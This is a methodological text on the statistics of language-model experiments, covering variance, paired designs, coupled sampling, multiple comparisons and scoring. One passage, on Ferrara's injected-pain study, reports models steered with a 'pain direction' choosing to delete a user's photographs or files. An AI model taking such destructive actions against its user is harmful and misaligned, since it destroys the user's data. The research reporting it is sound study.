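Model C already gives the cautious answer 96% of the time, so its share can rise by at most 4 points. Its small effect may reflect this ceiling rather than a weaker response to the sentence. In log-odds, which have no ceiling, the review sentence moves model C by 0.71 and model A by 0.29. Which model the sentence affects more therefore depends on the scale. A company that wants to know how many customers will get different advice should use percentage points, but it has to choose the scale before seeing the results. A difference in direction, with one model becoming more cautious and the other less, would appear on either scale.

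The best remedy is to use questions on which every model's baseline is well away from 0% and 100%. The company can find such questions in a pilot, but it should then collect new baseline responses. Some questions will have fallen in the middle of the range by chance, and their shares will tend to move back towards the extremes when the company asks again.

A related problem is that a model can look stable because it gives nearly the same answer to everything. When Young and Matthews asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini put 93% of the patients in the most urgent category. Swapping gender and name changed 11.6% of its ratings, almost the same as with the standard prompt. But if only 7% of the ratings fall outside one category, at most about 14% of the pairs can differ, and pairing the ratings at random would give about 13%. Young and Matthews rightly treat this flip rate as uninformative.

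### From a few models to models in general

The uncertainty within each model is enough to support a claim about models A, B and C, but generalising to language models as a whole means treating the three as a very small sample. Their effects of 7, 4 and 2 points have a mean of 4.3, and a standard 95% interval based on the variation between models runs from about −2 to 11 points. Adding more questions would not narrow it much, because the models themselves differ.

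Even that interval assumes that the company drew its models at random from some population. In practice, researchers choose models they can get and afford, and different companies train their models on much of the same text. Two sizes of one model, or a model and a fine-tuned copy, add less evidence than two unrelated models.

*EQUITRIAGE* tested five models from five companies and got different results. Young and Matthews divided the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating by the number in which the man did, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. The ratio was 2.15 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 1.34 for Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-4.1 Nano (1.11) and Mistral Small 3.2 (0.92), the intervals included 1. Nemotron 3 Super also had a ratio of 0.92, but its interval just excluded 1. DeepSeek's interval, 1.90 to 2.44, lies far above Mistral's, 0.82 to 1.03, so these two models differ. A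 study of only DeepSeek and Gemini would have suggested that language models generally underrate women's emergencies, and a study of only the other three would have missed the problem.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

At temperature 0, outputs still vary because of rounding errors that depend on the server's load. These tiny errors matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a rounding error can reverse their order, and everything after that word may differ.

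*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The outputs diverged much less with 32-bit numbers than with a common 16-bit format. Over longer periods, the provider may also change its hardware, software or the model itself. Joshi and colleagues point out that OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with its responses to help users notice such changes.

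Researchers who run a model themselves can remove most of this variation. Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times and got 80 different completions. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this method to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. The fixed order slows the model, and customers of a commercial provider usually can't demand it.

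How much variation remains depends on the model and on what counts as a different output. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature 0 and divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. The ratio was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for a small Llama model, which would be about seven and three distinct texts in 30 runs. Any change of wording makes a text distinct, so these ratios probably overstate how often the substance of an answer changed.

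Young and Matthews measured changes in the rating itself. They sent each of 500 patient descriptions to Gemini 3 Flash twice at temperature 0. Two of the 499 valid pairs got different ratings (0.4%, 95% interval 0.05% to 1.4%), well below the 5% they had set in advance as the limit of chance variation. All five models changed more than 5% of their ratings when gender and name were swapped, so Young and Matthews concluded that all five were sensitive to gender.

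But *EQUITRIAGE* measured the repeat rate of Gemini alone, and it contains evidence that the other models were much less stable. One of its four prompts left out the patient's name, age and gender and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". The two descriptions in a pair differed only in gender and name, so this prompt should have made them identical.

| Model | Ratings changed by swapping gender and name | Ratings that differed within a pair after removing name, age and gender |
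|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews treat the last column as the result of an attempt to reduce bias. If the paired texts were identical, the column is a null test for each model. In that case, the swap changed no more of DeepSeek's, Mistral's and Nemotron's ratings than asking about the same text twice did, and the 5% limit was far too low. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain Nemotron's 63.5%, so its provider may not have applied the temperature setting. The comparison is imperfect because removing a patient's age may make a case harder to rate and the ratings less stable.

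Random changes cannot explain DeepSeek's bias against women, a ratio of 2.15, because they should favour men and women equally often and so pull the ratio towards 1. With name, age and gender removed, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.00.

### Coupled sampling

Researchers can also keep the randomness and give two arms the same random numbers. In the *Gumbel-max* method, the software draws a random number u(t) for every possible token t, from a bell-like, lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest value of

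log p(t) + u(t),

where p(t) is the token's probability. Over many draws, this picks each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling does. In *coupled sampling*, both arms use the same values of u(t) at each position in the text. If they assign the same probabilities, they pick the same token.

Suppose a model gives a one-word answer to a question, and the review sentence raises its probability of "cautious" from 55% to 62%. Two independent samples differ 49% of the time, and most of those differences are luck. With coupled samples, any draw that produces "cautious" under the baseline also produces it with the review sentence. The answers differ in only 7% of draws, always in the direction of the true effect. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, give the general rule for the scores R₁ and R₂ of two arms:

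variance of R₁ − R₂ with independent samples = variance with coupled samples + 2 × covariance of the coupled scores.

In the example, coupling reduces the variance from 0.483 to 0.065, so the company would need about a seventh as many samples of that question for the same precision. Coupling would not reduce the noise from the choice of these 40 questions. For one-word answers, anyone with access to the model's probabilities could read the 55% and 62% directly.

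The gain is smaller in practice. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about computer science, and found that coupling needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same error. The saving was as much as 75% for very similar models, but disappeared for very different ones because their scores were no longer correlated.

Coupling also becomes less effective as the text gets longer. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, edited a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, then reused the random numbers behind sentences from the original model. The new sentences often began identically and changed "Paris" to "Rome", but then moved on to different subjects. Once two texts differ by a word, the same random numbers apply to different probabilities, and small differences build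 up. The pairs also depend on the sampling method. Each response can have the same probability under two methods that pair the responses differently, so "what the model would have written" is partly a matter of definition, as Ravfogel and colleagues explain.

The method requires control over sampling, which commercial interfaces rarely offer. To compare two models, they must also share a vocabulary. This requirement is met automatically when only the prompt changes. For example, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records the random numbers behind a piece of student writing, changes the target score in the prompt, and reuses the same numbers to generate a similar text of a different standard.

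Coupling leaves the average difference between two arms unchanged, but it changes any measure that depends on how responses are paired, such as a flip rate or a win rate. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers from six Llama models. With independent samples, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy tied for first place. With coupled samples, more comparisons between individual answers ended in ties, and the original model alone came first. A null test needs fresh random numbers, because a coupled repeat of the baseline would reproduce every answer and show no chance variation.

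### A full layout: the study of injected pain states

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, combined many of these elements in one experiment. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had earlier found a "pain direction" in several open models. This direction is a pattern in a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. When they added the pattern to the activations, fine-tuned models more often chose to delete a user's photographs. Ferrara asked whether a model can report that the pattern is active.

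He tested five configurations: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion, each Qwen model with and without a small add-on trained to stop it from denying feelings. Each configuration performed 120 neutral tasks while he added one of six directions (pain, sadness, fear or one of three random patterns) at one of four strengths. He then asked what had changed, using three wordings of the question and two contexts. In the "state" context, the model's activations for the task and its answer still included the added direction. In the "text-only" context, the model processed the same altered answer with nothing added. A shared sham condition, with no direction added at any point, completed the layout:

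120 tasks × 3 wordings × (6 directions × 4 strengths × 2 contexts + 1 sham) = 17,640 reports per configuration.

The task is the block, so Ferrara could compare the reports on a task with and without the added state. Each comparison deals with a different alternative explanation:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Sham | The model reports a change whether or not there was one |
| Random directions that disrupt the output as much as pain does | The model notices any disturbance |
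| Sadness and fear | The model calls any negative state pain |
| Text-only context | The model infers the state from its own altered words |
| A classifier trained on the activations | The state has faded before the model reports |
| A copy trained to report the state | The report could not have expressed the state |

Almost no model named the pain. In 35 of the 36 combinations of configuration, wording and strength across the three smaller configurations, none of the 120 reports named it. In the remaining combination, 4 of 120 reports did, but so did 3 of 120 in the text-only context. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen without the add-on answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports. When none of 120 reports named the pain, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%.

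Without the last two controls, this silence could have meant that the added state was too weak or had disappeared. But the classifier distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy at the point where the report began, compared with 58 to 77% from the text alone. In the four configurations where Ferrara trained a copy to report the state, the copy correctly identified pain on all 40 held-out tasks. This shows only that the information can reach the answer. When he trained copies on some directions and tested them on others, they mostly failed, and the Qwen copy called sadness "pain" every time.

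One objection is that the direction was no longer active while the model answered, so Ferrara ran another version in which it stayed on throughout the question and the report. At the highest strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports, but with the same direction active it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages written by someone else. The direction was affecting all its judgements of emotion, so the first figure can't be taken as evidence of successful self-report. At a moderate strength, where the models still answered normally, no configuration named pain in more than 1.9% of reports.

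Ferrara also repeated a version of the earlier behavioural test, in which a model chooses between two buttons. In 38.4% of trials with the pain direction active, the larger Qwen model without the add-on chose a button that promised relief but deleted the user's files. It never chose that button in the sham condition. Ferrara ran each condition with the buttons in both orders. With the pain direction active, the model chose the harmful button 67.3% of the time when it came first and 9.4% when it came second. If he had used only one order, he would have found either a very large effect or a modest one.

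## Noise, sample size and multiple comparisons

The company estimated that the review sentence raises model A's share of cautious answers by 7 percentage points. If it repeated the experiment with 40 new questions, it would get a different figure, because the questions would differ and because the model's answers to the same question vary. Taking more samples per question reduces only the noise from varying answers, while adding questions reduces both kinds.

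### Prediction variance and data variance

Give each response a score of 1 if it is cautious and 0 if it isn't. Let Y be the score of one response to a randomly drawn question x. Let μ(x) be the probability of a cautious answer to that question, and μ the average of μ(x) over all the questions the company might have written. The distance between one score and the overall average has two parts:

Y − μ = [μ(x) − μ] + [Y − μ(x)].

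The variance is the average of the square of this distance. Squaring the right-hand side also produces a product of the two brackets, but that product averages to zero, because the scores for any one question average out to its own μ(x). This leaves

Var(Y) = average of [μ(x) − μ]² + average of [Y − μ(x)]²,

or total variance = data variance + prediction variance. Statisticians call this the law of total variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied it to language models and derived formulas for standard errors and sample sizes that several later studies build on.

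Model A gives the cautious answer 55% of the time under the baseline, so the total variance of its scores is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.248. Suppose the prediction variance, averaged over the questions, is 0.16. The remaining 0.088 is data variance, so the probability of a cautious answer has a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points across questions.

### The standard error of a paired difference

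To estimate the effect of the review sentence, the company averages the K responses to each question under each condition, subtracts one average from the other, and takes the mean of the N differences. Let ω² be the variance of the true effect between questions, and let σ₀² and σ₁² be the prediction variances under the baseline and the review sentence. Averaging K independent responses divides the prediction variance by K, and averaging over N questions divides everything by N. Miller's formula for the standard error is therefore

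SE = √[(ω² + σ₀²/K + σ₁²/K) / N].

Pairing helps because of what ω² contains. If μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) are the probabilities of a cautious answer under the two conditions,

ω² = Var(μ₀) + Var(μ₁) − 2 Cov(μ₀, μ₁).

Questions that get cautious answers under one condition usually get them under the other too, so the covariance is positive and cancels much of the data variance.

Suppose ω² is 0.01, which means the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the prediction variance is 0.16 in each condition. With 40 questions and five samples per question in each condition, the standard error is √[(0.01 + 0.064)/40], or 4.3 points. If the company gave each condition its own set of 40 questions, differences between questions would not cancel, and the standard error would be about 7.5 points.

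The company needs the separate variances only to plan the experiment. Afterwards, it can divide the standard deviation of its 40 differences by √40 to get a standard error that includes both kinds of noise.

### The smallest difference an experiment can detect

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all estimates would fall below that threshold. For 80% of them to exceed it, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable difference with 80% power is therefore (1.96 + 0.84) × SE, or 2.8 standard errors. With 90% power, it is 3.24 standard errors.

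| Questions × samples | Responses per condition | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 5 | 200 | 4.3 points | 12 points |
| 40 × 20 | 800 | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| 160 × 5 | 800 | 2.2 points | 6 points |

The company's planned experiment is too small to reliably detect an effect of 7 points, which it would find only about 37% of the time. An estimate would have to exceed 8.4 points to be significant, so any significant estimate of that effect would exaggerate it. Under these variances, reaching the standard error of 3 points assumed earlier for models A and B would take about 12 samples per question. Comparing the effects in two models requires even more data. If the two estimates are independent, the planned experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more between the effects.

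With 40 questions, no number of samples could bring the minimum detectable difference below 4.4 points, because the data variance would remain. Adding questions can keep lowering it past that limit, but requires writing new ones.

For comparison, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calculated at the planning stage that detecting a rise from 50% to 57% would require 796 observations per condition if all were independent. The company can detect the same 7-point difference with 800 responses to 40 questions, but only because pairing removes most of the variance in the data.

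Researchers can also apply the factor of 2.8 to a nonsignificant result. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of the memories that language models keep between conversations, found a difference of 0.009 between two conditions over 172 items. The study's minimum detectable difference was about 0.033, so the result is as compatible with a small effect as with none. Detecting an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many items.

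*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) points out that comparing a finished result with its minimum detectable difference only restates the p-value. The confidence interval is more useful once the result is known. For the memory study, it ran from −0.014 to 0.033, so the data are compatible with effects in that range.

### Repeats, paraphrases and shared sources

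If the company pairs each baseline response with one response under the review sentence and treats the 200 pairs as independent, it underestimates the standard error, and the problem gets worse with more samples per question. With 200 pairs, the naive standard error is √(0.33/200), or 4.1 points, close to the correct 4.3. With 100 samples per question, it would be 0.9 points, half the correct 1.8. Further samples would keep shrinking the naive figure towards zero, even though the company still has only 40 questions.

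Paraphrases create the same problem. If the review sentence has a large effect on one wording of a question about loans, it probably has a large effect on the others. A *clustered* standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each question before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over questions (Σ over responses within the question (d − d̄))²].

Here d is the difference for one paraphrase or repeat, and d̄ is the average of all n differences. If every question has the same number of paraphrases and repeats, the company can get practically the same result by averaging the differences within each question and calculating the standard error from the 40 averages.

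Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 10% larger. The two standard errors are often closer for a difference between two conditions, because whatever makes a passage hard under both conditions cancels out.

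Separate questions can also share a source. If the company's 40 questions were really ten scenarios in four versions each, it should cluster by scenario. With m questions per source and a correlation of ρ between questions from the same source, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of each school maths problem. A score based on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten versions of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

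The correlation was 0.74, so the formula predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times that of a sample of 100 different templates. The actual ratio was 3.5, because such a sample includes much of the available pool and varies less than the formula assumes. With a correlation this high, using ten versions per template instead of five would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Clustered confidence intervals become unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole templates, and with ten templates only 85% of the intervals contained the true score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, only 53% did when all the tasks came from two software projects, because two projects provide too little information about how much projects differ.

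Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results, or from a pilot with at least 15 sources, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic. For a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage was still only 76% with ten templates.

### How large each kind of noise is

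In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which first appeared in December 2025, Sida Wang calculated the paired data, prediction and total noise for every pair of models with results on the same questions. This all-pairs comparison covered more than 100,000 pairs. For most tests, the total variance of the paired difference, with one answer per question, was close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is therefore about the same as that of one model's score.

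Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so averaging several answers per question often made comparisons much more precise. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Comparison | Standard error | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
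| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

An estimate of this size would just reach significance. To be detected 80% of the time, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 16 points in the first row and 3 to 6 in the last.

The gain can be larger for closely related models. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question, and 3.5 after averaging each run's results over five consecutive stages of training. Two conditions in the same model should also be closely related. But if the effect varies widely between questions, as in the earlier case of money and health, the data variance will be large and extra samples will help less. Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers and did not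 adjust for clusters.

The balance between prediction noise and data noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Miller had warned against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, using the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the prediction variance disappears, but the data variance rises to 1/4, the previous total. This makes the variance harder to reduce, because sampling more answers per question lowers only the prediction variance.

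Lowering the temperature can also change the average. If the probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 1, the average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. Miller recommends using the model's token probabilities when they are available and the answer is a single token. Otherwise, Miller recommends taking more samples until σ²/K is small compared with the data variance.

The company can estimate the variances from a pilot, but it has to correct for the number of samples per question. With five samples per question, the variance of the observed differences would be about 0.074, of which 0.064 is leftover prediction noise and 0.010 is data variance. In Wang's tests on maths problems, also with five samples, leaving out this correction made the estimated data variance wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

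Even the corrected estimate is imprecise. With 40 questions, the figure of 0.074 has a standard error of roughly 0.017, so the true data variance could easily be 0.03. The smallest detectable difference would then rise from 7 to 9.5 points with 40 questions and 20 samples per question, but only from 6 to 6.8 points with 160 questions and five samples per question. Using more questions is therefore safer when the data variance is uncertain.

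### Fixed questions and other sources of noise

Prediction noise alone is the right measure when the conclusions cover only the questions tested. Wang's examples are a set of important unsolved problems and a driving test with a published list of questions. If customers could choose only from the company's 40 questions, the company could leave out ω², and the standard error with 20 samples per question would fall from 2.5 to 2.0 points. The comparison between the baseline and its repeat also has no data variance, because the true difference is zero on every question.

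Some published results account only for prediction noise, even though their readers care about more than the tested questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, re-examined the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The published intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of models that are neighbours on the leaderboard. When Messing also includes variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlap for all 16 pairs.

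Messing's corrected standard errors also include variation from the choice of prompt wording and of judge, a language model that scores the responses. In two applications, rating safety and labelling political content, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding test items doesn't reduce this noise. Using data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals, each from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 pairs of answers, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all three judges and five prompts.

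The 53 to 70% range does not apply to every experiment. The safety ratings came from three judges, whose disagreements accounted for 73% of the variance, and so few judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges differ. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key rather than by a judge, prompt wording contributed only 2.7% of the variance. That figure depends on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing excluded one that led to many cut-off answers, and including it with those answers counted as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Messing's figures also describe average scores, not differences between conditions. A judge who is equally lenient towards two conditions does not affect the difference between them.

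The same reasoning applies to the wording of the condition. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the average effect of announcing a review, and the effect varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the experiment uses only one wording, the minimum detectable difference can't fall below 2.8 × 3, or 8.4 points, however many questions it uses. With nine wordings, the limit would be 2.8 points.

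### Counting the comparisons

Four conditions form six pairs, so three models give 18 comparisons within models. Comparing each of the six differences between conditions across the three pairs of models adds 18 interaction tests. Comparing all 12 sets of responses with one another takes 12 × 11 / 2, or 66, comparisons. Reporting separate results for money and health alongside the overall result would triple that to 198.

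If nothing has an effect, 5% of the tests will still be significant on average, or about one of the 18 comparisons within models. If those tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Many of them share responses, so the actual chance is probably somewhat lower.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. As *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) explains, it compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

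The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls a different quantity, the expected share of false positives among the results it calls significant. It compares the p-value in position i with 0.05 × i/m, finds the last one that is within its threshold, and accepts that result and all those above it. Suppose six comparisons give these p-values:

| Position | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
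|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.400 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Five results are significant without a correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni. Holm suits a short list of claims, each of which must be reliable on its own. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through many possibilities, such as which kinds of question to study further, where a follow-up experiment can rule out some false positives.

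A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every test the researchers ran, including those they don't report. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared the published MMLU scores of nine models. The ranking has eight gaps between neighbours, but nine models form 36 pairs, so Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36. Three of the eight gaps were not significant after this correction, though each would have been significant if tested alone. The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas used unpaired tests. A paired analysis might separate some of these models.

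Confidence intervals need a correction too. For fewer than 100 test items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák method, which widens the intervals so that there is a 95% probability that all of them contain their true values. For six comparisons, each interval extends 2.63 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of 1.96.

### Naming the main comparison

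Corrections make real effects harder to detect. With 40 questions and five samples, the company can detect a difference of 12 points in a single test. A Bonferroni correction raises this to 15 points for six comparisons and to between 16 and 17 points for 18 comparisons. If the company names one main comparison before the runs, it can test that comparison at the full 5% level.

The company can't choose which comparison to test after seeing the results. The smallest of 18 p-values is often below 0.05 even when nothing has any effect, and the comparison that produced it can easily seem like the obvious one to have tested. The plan should state the two conditions, the models, the measure and the direction of subtraction. Since the company is deciding about its product, the comparison would be the review sentence minus the baseline.

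Averaging the effect over several models is another way to keep a single main test. With the company's three models, this would reduce the minimum detectable difference to between 7 and 8 points, depending on how similarly the models respond to the same questions. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) used one test pooled over six models and found an effect of 12.8 points. It treated the results for individual models as exploratory and did not correct them for multiple comparisons, which is reasonable as long as nobody presents one of them as a finding.

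When one test isn't enough, researchers can choose a small group of primary comparisons. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) named ten comparisons between its model and its competitors as primary, used Holm's method to correct them for multiple testing, and labelled the rest secondary.

### Few questions and rare behaviours

The factors 1.96 and 2.8 apply when estimates follow a normal distribution. That is a reasonable approximation for the average of the company's 40 differences, unless a few questions dominate it. With only 40 questions, the standard error is itself uncertain, and the *t* distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.02.

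The normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, is much worse for a small number of yes-or-no results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, standard 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrapping, which resamples the questions, did not solve the problem.

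If a model gives a harmful answer to one of 40 questions, the standard interval for the true rate runs from −2.3% to 7.3%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0.4% to 12.9%. For an observed rate p over N questions, with z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N).

A Bayesian alternative starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates on the results. After S harmful answers to N questions, the rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. A third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

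For paired yes-or-no results, McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the two conditions differ. Suppose the company asks each of its 40 questions once per condition, and nine answers become cautious with the review sentence while two stop being cautious. If the sentence had no effect, each of the 11 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to two would be 0.065. The usual normal approximation gives 0.035, which would wrongly make the result significant at the 0.05 level. Chandrahas's software uses the exact calculation when fewer than 25 answers change. With several samples per question, the company could use a permutation test on the 40 average differences.

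Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian models for paired comparisons and for clusters of related questions. In their simulations with clusters, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. The test favoured this model because the simulated data followed its assumptions. When they changed some of those assumptions, the model generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation.

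Clusters matter especially for rare behaviours. Suppose none of the company's 200 responses to 40 questions under one condition is harmful. The standard formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. If the responses were independent, the Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 0% to 1.8%. But if some questions always get a harmful answer and the rest never do, the company has only 40 independent observations, and the upper limit is 8.8%. Sampling the same questions more often would not lower that limit, so the company would need more questions that might get a harmful answer.

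## Scoring responses without creating a difference

In the running example, a person, a program or another language model has to decide whether each of the company's 2,400 responses is cautious. Mistakes in these decisions can create a difference between conditions where there is none if they are more common in one condition. When they are equally common in every condition, they usually make a real difference look smaller than it is.

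### From text to data

| Score | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed category, such as "cautious" | Which option the response recommends | How firmly, and for what reasons |
| Graded rating, such as caution from 1 to 7 | Differences of degree | Which features of the text led to the rating |
| Token probabilities | How close the model came to a different answer | Whatever the model writes after the scored token |
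| Embedding | Overall subject and style | Any direct indication of what changed |

With fixed categories, the company should write a rule for borderline responses, such as "repay half the loan", before it reads any of them.

If a judge model gives graded ratings, the score can be either the number it writes or the average of all possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. *JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends reporting which score a study used, along with the range of the scale and the rule for extracting the score.

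The divergences described earlier require token probabilities, which don't always match what the model writes. *Look at the Text* (2024) scored small models on MMLU by the most probable first token and by the written answer. One version of Google's Gemma got 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer, while a Mistral model got about 53% by both. A condition that only makes a model open with a polite phrase could therefore change its first-token score without changing its answers.

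An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Comparing embeddings doesn't require the experimenter to choose categories in advance, but the result is hard to interpret. A closing remark about reviewers would change a response's embedding, while "repay the loan" and "don't repay the loan" can have very similar embeddings.

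### Responses that don't fit the scheme

Suppose the review sentence makes model A refuse to choose on some questions where it would otherwise have recommended the bolder option:

| | Baseline | Review sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 110 | 110 |
| Not cautious | 90 | 60 |
| Refused to choose | 0 | 30 |
| Cautious share of all responses | 55% | 55% |
| Cautious share without refusals | 55% | 65% |

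Dropping the refusals raises measured caution by 10 points, although no more customers get the cautious recommendation. The sentence made the model refuse more often, which a third category would record correctly.

Excluding missing responses is safe if the reasons they are missing are unrelated to what the answers would have been. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) makes this argument for simulated survey answers whose absence depended on an item's position in the questionnaire. Refusals rarely meet this condition, because they depend on the question's content. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), Llama 3.1 refused at different rates for different groups. Bias tests miss this difference if they filter out refusals before scoring.

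A few refusals can remove much of the data from one condition. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to a Llama model and excluded any questionnaire with more than two missing answers on one trait. Only 37 of 1,500 baseline answers were refusals, but they eliminated 5 of the 15 baseline questionnaires. The model refused no questions when the researchers steered it towards a high level of a trait.

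Answers cut off by the token limit cause the same problem. In a pilot for *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), 50 to 53% of answers were cut off when the prompt included extra context, and 38.6% when it did not. In one condition, accuracy was 63.6% as reported and 82.9% among complete answers. Neither figure is reliable, because the first penalises long answers and the second may favour easy questions. The researchers discarded the pilot.

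Reasoning models are especially prone to truncation because they can use up the output limit on reasoning before they answer. In *Same question, different history* (2026), one such model completed about 23% of its answers and another about 80%. The rates rose to about 95% and 99% after the researchers switched off reasoning in both models and raised the limit for one. An experimenter who switches off reasoning has to do so under every condition.

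*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) recommends limits that cut off fewer than 5% of responses, and *Seeking in Space* (2026) leaves a model out of the ranking for any setting where truncation or overflow affects more than 15%. In a controlled comparison, the difference in truncation rate between conditions matters more than the overall rate. If 5% of answers are cut off in one condition and none in the other, counting the cut-off answers as "not cautious" can lower the first condition's share of cautious answers by up to 5 percentage points.

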